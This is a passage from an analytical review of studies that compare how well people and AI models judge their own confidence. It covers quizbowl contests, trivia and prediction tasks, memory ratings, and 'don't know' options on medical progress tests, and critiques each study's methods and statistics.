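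### How GRACE was built

Six writers and ten editors produced 243 questions, each with about five sentences of clues. After each sentence, the writers could see what GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, guessed and how confident it was. They were told to revise each question until all of GPT-3.5's guesses before the last two sentences were wrong. Editors checked that the clues were accurate and pointed to only one answer, and the writers tried to make sure most people could answer by the end.

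Seventeen human teams and three models then played 93 matches, 55 between a human team and a model and 38 between two human teams. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from the French company Mistral.

The researchers worked out in advance when each model would buzz. They gave it the first clue, then the first two, and so on, each time recording its guess and the guess's token probability. A model buzzed as soon as this probability passed a threshold of about 97% for the two GPT models and 95% for Mistral. The researchers based the thresholds on a 2023 contest with other questions, aiming for the best chance of a correct answer before the average player buzzed. During a match, the reading stopped at the point where the model buzzed, and someone announced its guess.

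In a tournament, players reveal what they think only when they buzz. Sung and colleagues therefore ran a separate survey in which 15 people each worked through 35 to 40 questions alone. After every clue, participants wrote down a guess, however unsure they were, and said whether they would have buzzed. One participant called the survey "remarkably hard".

### Who knew more, and who buzzed better

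The questions were difficult for the models. GPT-4o guessed correctly 9% of the time after a fifth of the clues, 32% after three fifths and 54% after all of them, and GPT-4 did about the same. But when Sung and colleagues ranked the surveyed players by score, the lower three quarters were less accurate than both models for most of the question.

The human teams were nevertheless better at choosing when to answer. Among the top quarter of teams, the rate of correct buzzes peaked at more than twice that of the best model. GPT-4's rate was below that of half the human teams for most of the question. Both GPT models also interrupted with wrong answers more often than the human teams, especially early in the question, when they had little information.

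Several human players found GPT-4 "too aggressive" during the matches, and one remarked that the models knew a lot but were "quite bad at gauging how well they knew something". For a question about Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. No human player gave an answer so far from the right one. Models did best when a clue contained a distinctive name, such as the Midwood neighbourhood in a question about Brooklyn, and worst when it described something without naming it.

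GPT-4o complicates the picture. Its ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes was slightly better than the human players' in every subject, while GPT-4's was worse in every subject. GPT-4o can have had more wrong buzzes and still a better ratio if it also had more correct ones. It won most of its games too, according to the results in QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*:

| Model | Games against human teams | Games won |
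|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20 | 3 |

(These add up to 56 games, one more than Sung and colleagues report.) The table rules out any simple claim that people beat the models. But winning a game takes knowledge and speed as well as judgment, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4o knew its limits better than its opponents did. The strongest human teams had better buzzing records than all three models, but weaker teams did not always. Sung and colleagues warn that the skill of the people chosen can change the outcome of such a comparison.

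### Buzzing on right and wrong guesses

One objection to judging self-knowledge by tournament buzzes is that someone who knows less will be wrong more often when they buzz, even if they judge their own guesses equally well. Two players might be equally good at telling their right guesses from their wrong ones, each buzzing on 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If half of the first player's guesses are right but only a fifth of the second player's are, 86% of the first player's buzzes will be correct, compared with 60% of the second's.

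Sung and colleagues used the survey to deal with this, since it recorded each person's guess after every clue. They calculated how often people would have buzzed when their guess was right and how often when it was wrong, and did the same for the models. On most questions, people buzzed on more than half of their right guesses, while the models buzzed on less than 45% of theirs. People were also usually less likely than the models to buzz on a wrong guess, and GPT-4 was the most likely to do so.

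This is the best evidence in GRACE. A respondent's overall accuracy no longer directly affects either rate, so knowing less can't by itself explain the models' worse decisions, and the models mostly knew more than the people did anyway. The survey also removes the advantage of playing in a team, where several specialists cover more subjects than one person could.

It also partly answers a second objection, that the researchers may have picked a bad threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a model buzz on more of its right guesses but also on more of its wrong ones, and raising it does the reverse. Where the models did worse than people on both rates, no change of threshold could have closed both gaps. The problem there is discrimination, meaning how well the token probabilities separated right guesses from wrong ones.

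Some doubts remain, partly because the sample is small. The researchers had too few players to split them into quarters, so they used halves. Also, a sensible player should wait to buzz when a right guess is only a lucky hunch, and a model that guesses right by association may have more of these hunches than a person does.

The survey also had its own scoring, and people played without an opponent. A correct buzz earned up to 20 points at the start of a question, falling to zero by the end, and a wrong one lost 5. Halfway through the clues, a correct buzz earned 10 points, as in a match, but a quarter of the way through it earned 15. This gave people an extra reason to buzz early, which may have made them buzz more often on right guesses, but it can't explain why they buzzed less often on wrong ones.

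As more clues appeared, people became more likely to buzz on a right guess and the models became less likely. Sung and colleagues conclude that additional clues strengthen people's confidence but not the models'. Part of the models' decline could come from the counting method, which ignores everything after the first buzz. The questions on which a model is surest drop out early, leaving those on which its confidence had not yet reached the threshold. But people's easy questions also drop out early, and their rate of buzzing on right guesses still rose.

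### How far the design favoured people

The writers chose clues that GPT-3.5 failed on, which makes a model look less accurate than it would on ordinary questions. The instructions for GRACE also encouraged clues on which GPT-3.5 was confident and wrong, so a model looks more overconfident too. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same company and may well share some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. After three fifths of the clues, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time on an older set of quiz questions, also written to trip up computers, and 31% of the time on GRACE. The wrong buzzes therefore show that these models can be badly overconfident, but not how often they would be in a normal quiz.

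The threshold came from a contest on ordinary questions, where a token probability of 97% may have been a good sign that the answer was right. It was a much poorer sign on questions full of traps. People had also learned when to answer from ordinary questions, but they could become more cautious once they noticed the traps, while the models' threshold stayed the same all day.

A fixed threshold is also a crude buzzing rule. In *Quizbowl* (2019), Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues found that a fixed threshold buzzed too aggressively, especially early in the question, and that small neural networks trained to decide when to buzz did far better. GPT-4's early mistakes fit that pattern. Some of the rashness that players saw may have come from the GRACE researchers' buzzing rule, and a better rule could have used the same confidence estimates more effectively.

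For the GPT models, the tournament may have used the weaker of two confidence measures. It used token probabilities, but Sung and colleagues also asked models to state a probability with each guess. GPT-4o's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.34 with token probabilities and 0.27 with stated ones, and GPT-4 showed a similar difference. Both measures did worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25.

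### CalScore

Sung and colleagues also propose a measure of their own, CalScore, which is meant to combine a model's confidence with the timing of human answers. For one question q, it is

CalScore(q) = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − hₜ) × gₜ × cₜ)

Here gₜ is 1 if the model's guess at clue t is right and −1 if it is wrong, and cₜ is its confidence. The weight (1 − hₜ) is supposed to be the share of people who have not yet answered correctly, so mistakes count for more while people are still in the dark. The function r converts the average, which lies between −1 and 1, to a scale from 0 to 1:

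r(x) = (σ(x) − σ(−1)) / (σ(1) − σ(−1)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A CalScore of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Without the weight (1 − hₜ), the formula gives what the paper calls model calibration error.

The name is misleading. Take a respondent who is right half the time and always says 50%, which is perfect calibration. Half of the terms are 0.5 and half are −0.5, so the average is zero. Since r(0) is exactly 0.5, the respondent gets an error of 0.5, halfway to the worst score. The same calculation for some other respondents, each with constant confidence, shows what the formula measures instead:

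| Share right | Stated confidence | Ordinary calibration error | Brier score | GRACE's unadjusted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first two respondents are both perfectly calibrated, but the one who knows more gets a much lower error, so the measure mixes calibration with accuracy. It also rewards misstated confidence. If the chance of being right is p, the average of gₜ × cₜ is c(2p − 1), which improves as c rises whenever p is above one half. A respondent therefore scores best by claiming 100% confidence in any guess that is more likely right than wrong, and 0% in all the others. A model that reported 0% every time would have an error of 0.50, lower than all six models that Sung and colleagues measured, whose unadjusted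 errors ranged from 0.584 to 0.825.

The human adjustment has problems too. Sung and colleagues calculate hₜ as the number of correct human buzzes so far divided by all human buzzes so far. If one team has buzzed correctly and ten have not yet buzzed, hₜ is 1, and the model's guess at that clue gets no weight.

All six models scored worse with the adjustment than without it, which the researchers read as a sign that models are especially badly calibrated compared with people. For verbalised confidence, the error rose from 0.584 to 0.588 for GPT-4 and from 0.790 to 0.881 for Mistral. But giving early clues more weight would raise the error of any respondent who is mostly wrong early and right later, even if they reported their confidence honestly. The human players never stated a probability, so they have no CalScores to compare with the models'. The published breakdown by subject is also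 inconsistent with Mistral's adjusted score, because it lists CalScores between 0.77 and 0.81 for verbalised confidence, which can't average to 0.881 but do match the unadjusted 0.790.

So the case that people judged their guesses better rests on the buzzing rates, and CalScore adds little to it.

### Contests in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, QANTA put people and AI systems on the same teams, and any team member could buzz. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, analysed 24 games between teams drawn from 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Outside contestants had built these systems on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, often adding steps to check answers or adjust confidence.

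People were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes and the AI systems on 29.4%. The systems do not seem to have known less. On a separate set of questions that teams discussed before answering, people's first answers were right 43% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59% of the time. Gor and colleagues conclude a little too quickly that people were better calibrated. Only 18% of the questions were answered by a person before any AI system had buzzed, so the systems were probably often answering from fewer clues. At 10 points for a right answer and −5 for a wrong one, the systems' buzzes still earned about 5.6 points each on average, compared with 7 for people.

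Better evidence comes from a rule that let human players mute an AI teammate. One system was given a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and buzzed with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on throughout.

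As with GRACE, the question writers targeted known weaknesses of AI systems. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a question about the composer Clara Schumann on which people were often cautious and waited, while AI systems confidently answered Liszt or Chopin.

The 2026 contest added pictures to the clues. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the entry with the highest overall score on the leaderboard. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and buzzed only when the model's stated confidence was at least 90%. Das and Provath had also instructed the model not to become confident because of an isolated number. The entry buzzed on 94.2% of the questions and was right on 72.5% of those, so its confidence when it buzzed was at least 17 points too high.

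It still scored well despite that overconfidence, because a wrong buzz lost only half as many points as a right one earned. The leaderboard tests each system against recorded human buzzes, and QANTA awards the points only if the system buzzes before the human did. The leaderboard measures only the systems, so we can't use it to learn whether people would have been more careful on the same questions. GPT-4.1-mini was also more than a year old by then and far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

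## Confidence ratings by people and chatbots on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies, run between November 2023 and March 2025, that asked people and chatbots for the same confidence ratings in the same way. After each answer, people and chatbots rated how likely it was to be right, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. The studies used the chatbots through the ordinary chat window, always in the best free version available. This comparison is more direct than the one in GRACE, where the quiz players never stated a probability and the models' buzzes depended on token probabilities that ordinary users don't see.

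### Five tasks

Study 1 covered the last ten weeks of the regular season in the NFL, the American football league. Each week, about 50 new participants predicted the winner of every game after seeing where it would take place and how both teams had done so far. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard did the same task once a week. ChatGPT would not process the spreadsheet of past results in the final week, so it completed nine sessions and Bard completed ten.

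Study 2 took place the day before the Academy Awards of March 2024. Participants predicted the winners in nine categories with five nominees each, and the two chatbots (Bard was now called Gemini) each completed the task 15 times. In Study 3, a game like Pictionary, participants had 15 seconds to say what each of 20 amateur sketches showed.

The last two studies used factual questions with two possible answers. The questions in Study 4 were tedious to look up. One asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). Study 5 asked questions about an unnamed American university, such as which of two sports teams had better grades, using data that were not on the internet.

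In Studies 3 to 5, after a few practice items with feedback, the participants and chatbots also estimated beforehand how many items they would get right. The table gives right answers and estimates as rounded percentages of the items in each task. AUROC, the measure of discrimination, is calculated from all the answers pooled within each group of people or set of chatbot sessions.

| Task and respondents | Right | Estimated before | Estimated after | AUROC |
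|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Football** | | | | |
| 502 people | 61% | – | 59% | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, 9 sessions | 66% | – | 67% | 0.55 |
| Bard, 10 sessions | 57% | – | 66% | 0.60 |
| **2. Academy Awards** | | | | |
| 106 people | 41% | – | 48% | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, 15 sessions | 58% | – | 65% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 15 sessions | 68% | – | 68% | 0.58 |
| **3. Drawings** | | | | |
| 164 people | 62% | 66% | 64% | 0.79 |
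| ChatGPT-4, 30 sessions | 63% | 66% | 80% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30 sessions | 5% | 50% | 72% | 0.74 |
| **4. General facts** | | | | |
| 110 people | 52% | 51% | 44% | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 100 sessions | 63% | 78% | 78% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 100 sessions | 45% | 67% | 75% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 100 sessions | 73% | 64% | 68% | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, 100 sessions | 60% | 67% | 62% | 0.48 |
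| **5. University facts** | | | | |
| 110 people | 52% | 60% | 56% | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 100 sessions | 54% | 76% | 76% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 100 sessions | 56% | 59% | 67% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 100 sessions | 64% | 63% | 68% | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, 100 sessions | 47% | 60% | 58% | 0.54 |

Cash and colleagues compared the size of chatbots' and people's errors in estimated totals 24 times, counting estimates before and after the task separately. The chatbots did better than people in 13 comparisons, about the same in four and worse in seven. But eight of those 13 better results came from Anthropic's two Claude models, which did better than people every time (once only marginally). ChatGPT and Gemini together did better than people in five comparisons, about the same in four and worse in seven.

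The researchers also chose tasks on which chatbots were likely to be unsure. In the Psychonomic Society's podcast *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Trent Cash says that a chatbot asked for a country's capital would almost always answer correctly and with high confidence. The table is therefore a poor guide to how overconfident chatbots are on everyday questions.

### How much of the error is luck

For each person or chatbot session, Cash and colleagues calculated the difference between the estimated and the actual share of right answers, ignoring its sign. They call this calibration error, though it differs from the measure of that name described earlier, which groups answers by confidence. In Study 1 the results were:

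| | Right | Estimated | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

An error of 15.7 points looks bad, but much of it was unavoidable. Suppose someone knows that each of their predictions has a 60% chance of being right. With 15 games, about the weekly average in the study, the best estimate is nine right. The actual number will often be seven or 11 by luck alone. For n games and a probability p, the average gap between the estimate and the result is roughly

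0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which comes to about 10 points when p is 0.6 and n is 15. So even a perfect judge of their own ability would have a calibration error of about 10 points, and only the excess counts against people's self-knowledge. Luck also explains nearly all the differences between people's scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 12.6 points, almost exactly what you would get if everyone had the same 60% chance on every game.

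ChatGPT's error of 9.4 points is therefore about as low as it could be, but it achieved this by giving nearly the same estimate every week. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 17.0 for people's. Guessing 60% every week without looking at the games would have worked about as well. ChatGPT's estimates matched how predictable football is in general, but they don't show that it could tell which weeks it would predict well.

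The comparison also sets nine or ten sessions with one chatbot against hundreds of different people. Although ChatGPT's advantage over people was statistically significant, nine sessions leave its typical error uncertain, between about 4 and 15 points. In Study 2, the 15 sessions with each chatbot all depended on the same nine winners. One more surprise winner could therefore have lowered the score in nearly every session and undone Gemini's apparently perfect calibration, an average of 6.13 right against an average estimate of 6.13.

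With repeated sessions, a chatbot's error can fall below the formula's minimum. In Study 5, someone as accurate as Claude Sonnet, answering 30 questions, should have an average error of about two questions from luck. Sonnet's error was 1.1 before the task and 1.5 after it. Its 100 sessions produced much the same answers, so its score hardly varied, and a steady estimate near that score kept its error small. The people, by contrast, differed in what they knew and in which guesses were lucky.

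### Confidence in single answers

Most of the AUROC values in the table are poor. In football, neither people nor chatbots were much more confident about their right predictions than their wrong ones. The drawings were the exception, with values from 0.74 to 0.79. Both people and Gemini did well on this measure, although Gemini named fewer than one drawing in 20 correctly and grossly overestimated how many it had got right. Its calibration was terrible, but its discrimination was fair because it gave its few right guesses higher confidence than most of its wrong ones.

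People's AUROC of 0.50 in Study 4 is no better than chance. Cash and colleagues conclude that people largely assess themselves less accurately than chatbots on trivia. But people got only 52% of these two-choice questions right, and guessing alone would get about 50%. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about one answer in 22. A participant who was certain of that one answer and rated all the others as guesses would be assessing themselves perfectly, but their AUROC would be only about 0.55, because their right and wrong guesses would have the same confidence rating.

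By the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet knew about ten answers, so perfect self-assessment would have given it an AUROC of about 0.82, but its actual AUROC was 0.65. The assumption is too simple, because some questions were misleading (Gemini did worse than chance). Still, Sonnet's higher AUROC could come entirely from knowing more, so it doesn't show that Sonnet was better at judging what it knew.

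The result also depends on how the researchers calculate AUROC. When they pooled all the answers, chatbots did better than people in six of 14 comparisons and worse in none. When they calculated AUROC for each person or session and then averaged, chatbots did better in four and worse in four. Pooling puts people at a disadvantage, because one participant's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%. But each participant's value may be based on as few as nine answers, and Cash and colleagues treat those values as less reliable.

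### Estimates before and after the task

News of the research mostly concerned whether people and chatbots adjusted their confidence after the task. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the summary published by Carnegie Mellon University, that only the people seemed able to do so. Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and afterwards estimate about 16. He says the chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident.

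Studies 1 and 2 can't test this claim, because nobody estimated a total beforehand. The other three give these average errors, in numbers of items:

| | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3. Drawings (20 items)** | | | |
| People | 2.95 | 2.36 | Better |
| ChatGPT-4 | 1.47 | 3.67 | Worse |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.10 | 13.47 | Worse |
| **4. General facts (22 items)** | | | |
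| People | 3.51 | 3.72 | No clear change |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.39 | 3.42 | No clear change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.94 | 6.65 | Worse |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2.15 | 1.44 | Better |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.50 | 2.07 | Better |
| **5. University facts (30 items)** | | | |
| People | 4.84 | 4.28 | Better, but only marginally significant |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.39 | 6.62 | Worse |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.57 | 3.58 | Worse |
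| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.08 | 1.50 | Worse |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.98 | 3.64 | Better |

The summary is right about Study 3. In that study, the practice round showed Gemini the correct answers to five drawings, and at its usual rate it would have got almost none of them right. It still predicted that it would get 10 out of 20 right, got about one, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.

The summary is wrong about Study 4, where both Claude models improved and people did not. On average, people predicted a score of 11.2 and got 11.5, but afterwards they lowered their estimate to 9.7. This is less than the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin, and it contradicts their own ratings of single answers, which were on a scale that started at 50%.

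Study 5 only partly supports the summary. On average, people expected to get 18.0 right, got 15.5 right and afterwards estimated 16.7. These figures closely match Cash's example, but the reduction in people's error could be due to chance. Claude Haiku's error fell by less, but the reduction was statistically clearer because its sessions varied less. The claim that only people adjusted is therefore fully supported in just one of the three studies, which didn't include Claude.

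People adjusted in all three studies, in the sense that they lowered their estimates. Lowering an estimate helps someone who started too high and harms someone who started about right, which may be all that happened in Studies 4 and 5. In Study 3, people lowered their estimates by only 0.2 drawings on average, but their error fell by 0.6. A small cut applied equally to everyone couldn't reduce error that much, so at least some participants must have noticed how well they had done.

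### The feeling that an answer comes easily

Cash and colleagues explain the difference between people and chatbots with the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that people judge their knowledge from cues because they can't inspect it directly. Some cues are features of the task, such as how hard a word looks to memorize. Others are circumstances, such as a word's place at the end of a list, where people remember words better than in the middle. The rest come from the experience of doing the task, above all how easily an answer came to mind.

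The researchers think a chatbot almost certainly has access to features of the task, because it could learn from its training text which kinds of question are hard. They are unsure whether it has access to circumstances, though an instruction to take its time might count as one. They presume that chatbots have no feelings, and so no felt ease of recall. In the Psychonomic Society podcast, Daniel Oppenheimer explains how this would produce the results. Someone who has just guessed what 20 drawings show remembers that one was baffling and another simple, and can revise their estimate without being told the answers. A chatbot without such experiences has no new information to base a revision on.

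The theory predicts that people will improve after a task and chatbots will not. The results of Study 3 fit this well, but Claude Haiku improved twice, and Cash and colleagues say this needs further study. The theory also suggests that people should have an advantage when recalling facts but not when predicting events, where there is nothing to recall. The researchers found a hint of this in the AUROC values for individual participants, but they call it highly speculative. They ran the two prediction studies first, with older chatbots, so the type of task and the age of the chatbot changed together. In Study 4, which asked for facts, people had no such advantage.

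None of the studies measured how easy each answer felt, for example by timing the answers or asking for difficulty ratings. They also can't rule out that the chatbots had a comparable signal, such as token probabilities, even if the chatbots failed to use it when estimating their scores. Oppenheimer was asked in the podcast whether people and chatbots judge their confidence by the same processes, and he said he wasn't sure the team entirely agreed.

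If people and chatbots both judge by how hard an item looks, they should be overconfident about the same items. In Study 3, the correlation between people's overconfidence and ChatGPT's across the 20 words was 0.91. The correlations between people and the four chatbots were between 0.51 and 0.67 in Study 5, but close to zero in Study 4. People and chatbots seem to use some of the same cues on some tasks, though they could also make the same mistakes for different reasons.

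*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) offers stronger evidence that models rely on how hard a question looks. The study analysed yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 leading models on six sets of test questions. If a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge, a model that is confident about a question should be right more often than one that is not confident about the same question. The difference was very small, and it disappeared once the analysis accounted for some models saying yes more readily than others. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

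Mathematics looked like an exception, but there the reasoning models tried to solve each problem before saying whether they could, which doesn't show that they knew in advance. The small sign of self-knowledge that Kadavath and colleagues found in their two models therefore does not seem to have developed much further. However, the analysis compares models only with each other, so we can't tell how much of people's confidence is personal in this sense.

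### Predicting memory and assessing exam answers

People can also judge in advance whether they will remember something. Huff and Ulakci (2025), in *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, asked 78 people to read 22 pairs of sentences. The second sentence was always easy to misread at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." The first sentence either fitted it (Bill has chronic alcoholism) or did not (Bill likes to play golf). Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 10 how memorable the second sentence was. They then saw 44 such sentences, half of them new, and said which they had read before.

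GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did the same rating task 100 times for each pair. Huff and Ulakci tested whether each set of ratings predicted which sentences people recognised. People's own ratings predicted recognition. With a fitting first sentence, the slope relating rating to recognition was 0.167 for people (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.316), while the highest slope for a GPT model was 0.045 (−0.159 to 0.248). All of the models' intervals included zero, with either kind of first sentence.

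People in this study predicted their own memory, knowing how carefully they had just read each sentence, whereas the models' ratings were used to predict other people's memory. The models never took a memory test, so the study did not test whether they can predict their own future memory, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way in their survey. A fairer baseline would be one person's ratings used to predict what someone else remembers, and people might find that hard too. Huff and Ulakci acknowledge the asymmetry and say it limits how far the models' failure can count as a failure of metacognition.

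The statistics are also weaker than the title suggests. The intervals for people and models overlap considerably, and Huff and Ulakci did not test the difference between them directly. Finding that one slope clearly differs from zero and another doesn't is not enough to show that the two slopes differ.

A much smaller study, *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent* (Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion. It gave 20 questions modelled on a professional exam for coaches to five chatbots and two people who had recently passed the real exam. For each situation, the chatbots and people chose the best and worst of several possible responses and rated their confidence in each choice. The study reports that the chatbots did better on every measure of metacognition.

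That isn't true of the best responses, where everyone got every question right and the people's confidence matched their score perfectly. The chatbots were slightly underconfident, by 7 points on average. The claim depends on the worst responses, where the people were right 30% of the time and the chatbots 40%:

| Worst responses | People | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30% | 40% |
| Overconfidence | 74 points | 21 points |
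| Brier score | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The people's figures can't be correct, because their accuracy and overconfidence add up to an average confidence of 104% on a scale that stops at 100%. The chatbots' average overconfidence of 21 points is misleading because it combines three models that were overconfident by 37 to 64 points with two that were underconfident by at least 20. The chatbots' confidence differed from their accuracy by about 39 points on average, regardless of direction.

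The answer key is doubtful too. One expert decided the right answers, after writing the questions with GPT-4, one of the chatbots tested. In the published example, a client is pleased about a promotion but anxious about the new duties. The best response is clearly to explore both feelings, but it is less clear whether telling the client to ignore the anxiety is worse than telling them to just work harder. People who had just passed the real exam agreed with the key only 30% of the time, so the key may be at fault as much as their confidence. Pavlović and colleagues had only two people and 20 questions, so they could not run statistical tests, and they say that the findings can't be generalized.

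### Other models and later results

*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* compared people with GPT-4 on several kinds of task and found a clearer human advantage than Cash and colleagues did. GPT-4 was right more often, but its confidence changed little, while people's confidence followed changes in their accuracy more closely. People also had better discrimination relative to how well they did the task. Adjusting for task performance matters because Claude Sonnet's better AUROC in Study 4 could have come from its greater knowledge.

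Other work suggests that models are most overconfident when they know least. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which every model was overconfident, by between 20 and 60 points. People's bias shrank when they were uncertain, but the models' bias grew because their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. Gemini's drawing results are an extreme example. The same paper cites research by Lacombe and colleagues in which giving models more room to reason made them more overconfident.

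The chatbots in Studies 3 to 5 had no feedback during the main task, so they could learn only from the experience of answering. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) showed models their past successes and failures. All remained overconfident, though some, especially Claude models, became much less so. Because the models tended to avoid risk, even a small drop in overconfidence led them to turn down many more risky tasks. More capable models generally learned more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every version of the smaller Claude Sonnet.

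These results mostly concern models that companies have since replaced, and at least one related ability has changed. Liu and colleagues report that in later work by Cash and Oppenheimer, GPT-5 was about as good as people at describing how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, while GPT-4o was not. But explaining a decision is different from estimating a score, so we don't know whether GPT-5 would notice that it had failed at 19 drawings out of 20.

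## Medical examinations and clinical judgement

Medical schools were using progress tests to see whether students would admit ignorance long before anyone tested chatbots for this. Students in every year of the course take these tests several times a year, and the questions cover everything a graduate should know. First-year students cannot answer most of them, so schools in several countries have offered them a "don't know" option. Tio, Schutte and colleagues (2016) defend the option in *The progress test of medicine* on the grounds that students need to learn that they cannot know everything.

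### The "don't know" option

On these tests a right answer earns 1 point and "don't know" earns 0. The penalty for a wrong answer depends on how many options the question has. Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, give the Dutch rule. With k options, a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) points, which is a whole point on a question with two options and a third of a point on a question with four. Educators call this formula scoring. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns on average

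p − (1 − p) / (k − 1)

points, which is above zero when p > 1/k. This is the earlier abstention rule with a penalty of 1/(k − 1), and the threshold is exactly the success rate of blind guessing.

The penalty therefore cancels only the benefit of blind guessing. One question in the study by Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues asks where surgeons usually divert the excess fluid in hydrocephalus: to the veins, the thoracic duct, the peritoneal cavity or the spinal cord. A student who can rule out only the spinal cord has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly and gains a ninth of a point on average by guessing. Ruling out two options triples that gain. Choosing "don't know" makes no difference to the average score of a student who has no idea, and it raises the average only if the student's hunches are worse than chance. A student who chooses it often may therefore know little, or may dislike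 risk.

Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, tried to separate knowledge from caution in an experiment with 337 Dutch radiology residents, who are doctors training as specialists. Each resident answered 100 true-or-false questions with a "don't know" option and a penalty for wrong answers, then another 100 without either. The researchers used the score without the option as their measure of knowledge. After they adjusted for that score, gender and length of training, use of "don't know" explained a further 8% of the variation in formula scores, which they attribute to differences in caution.

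The published averages also make it possible to check how well the residents chose when to abstain. Two randomly formed groups took the same questions, one with the option and one without:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| **With the option** | | |
| Right | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| Wrong | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| "Don't know" | 26.4% | 29.8% |
| **Without the option** | | |
| Right | 65.4% | 67.5% |

On both tests, the group without the "don't know" option had a higher share of right answers, and the difference was about half the share of "don't knows" in the other group. If the two groups were equally able, residents who had the option would have been right on about half the questions they declined, no better than tossing a coin, compared with 71% to 74% of those they chose to answer. As a group, then, they abstained on the right questions and lost almost nothing by doing so.

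This also casts some doubt on the 8%. A hundred true-or-false questions measure knowledge only roughly, with a reliability of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A resident who often chose "don't know" may have known less than their score suggested, in which case some of the 8% reflects knowledge.

Undergraduates seem to have more knowledge that goes unmeasured when they can use the option. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,914 students at seven Dutch medical schools that replaced their progress test, which had the option, with a computerized one that did not. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more questions unanswered generally did better on the new one. In the first-year group, leaving one standard deviation more questions unanswered was associated with measured ability 0.47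 standard deviations higher. This figure fell steadily to 0.22 in the fifth-year group.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two students face 200 four-option questions, and each can narrow 60 of them down to two options. The cautious student knows 80 other answers for certain, leaves the rest blank and scores 80. The bold student knows only 60 other answers for certain but also guesses on the 60 narrowed-down questions, getting 30 right and 30 wrong. This adds 20 points, so the bold student also scores 80. If both must answer every question, the cautious student can expect 125 right answers and the bold one 110.

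The radiology questions were true-or-false, so residents had no options to eliminate, which may be why their abstentions hid so little knowledge. Van Wijk and colleagues observed students without assigning them to conditions. At equal scores, a student with more blanks also has fewer wrong answers, and students who know when to leave a question blank may be better students in other ways. The effect varied considerably between groups of students and was reversed for some in the fifth year.

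A language model that never chose "don't know" on a progress test might still know which questions it couldn't answer. If the penalty for wrong answers only cancels the expected gain from blind guessing, always answering is the best strategy, and a model that had worked this out would behave in the same way as one that had no idea what it didn't know. To make a useful comparison, researchers could copy the radiology experiment by giving the model matched questions with and without the "don't know" option, then checking whether it would have done worse on the ones it declined.

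### MetaMedQA

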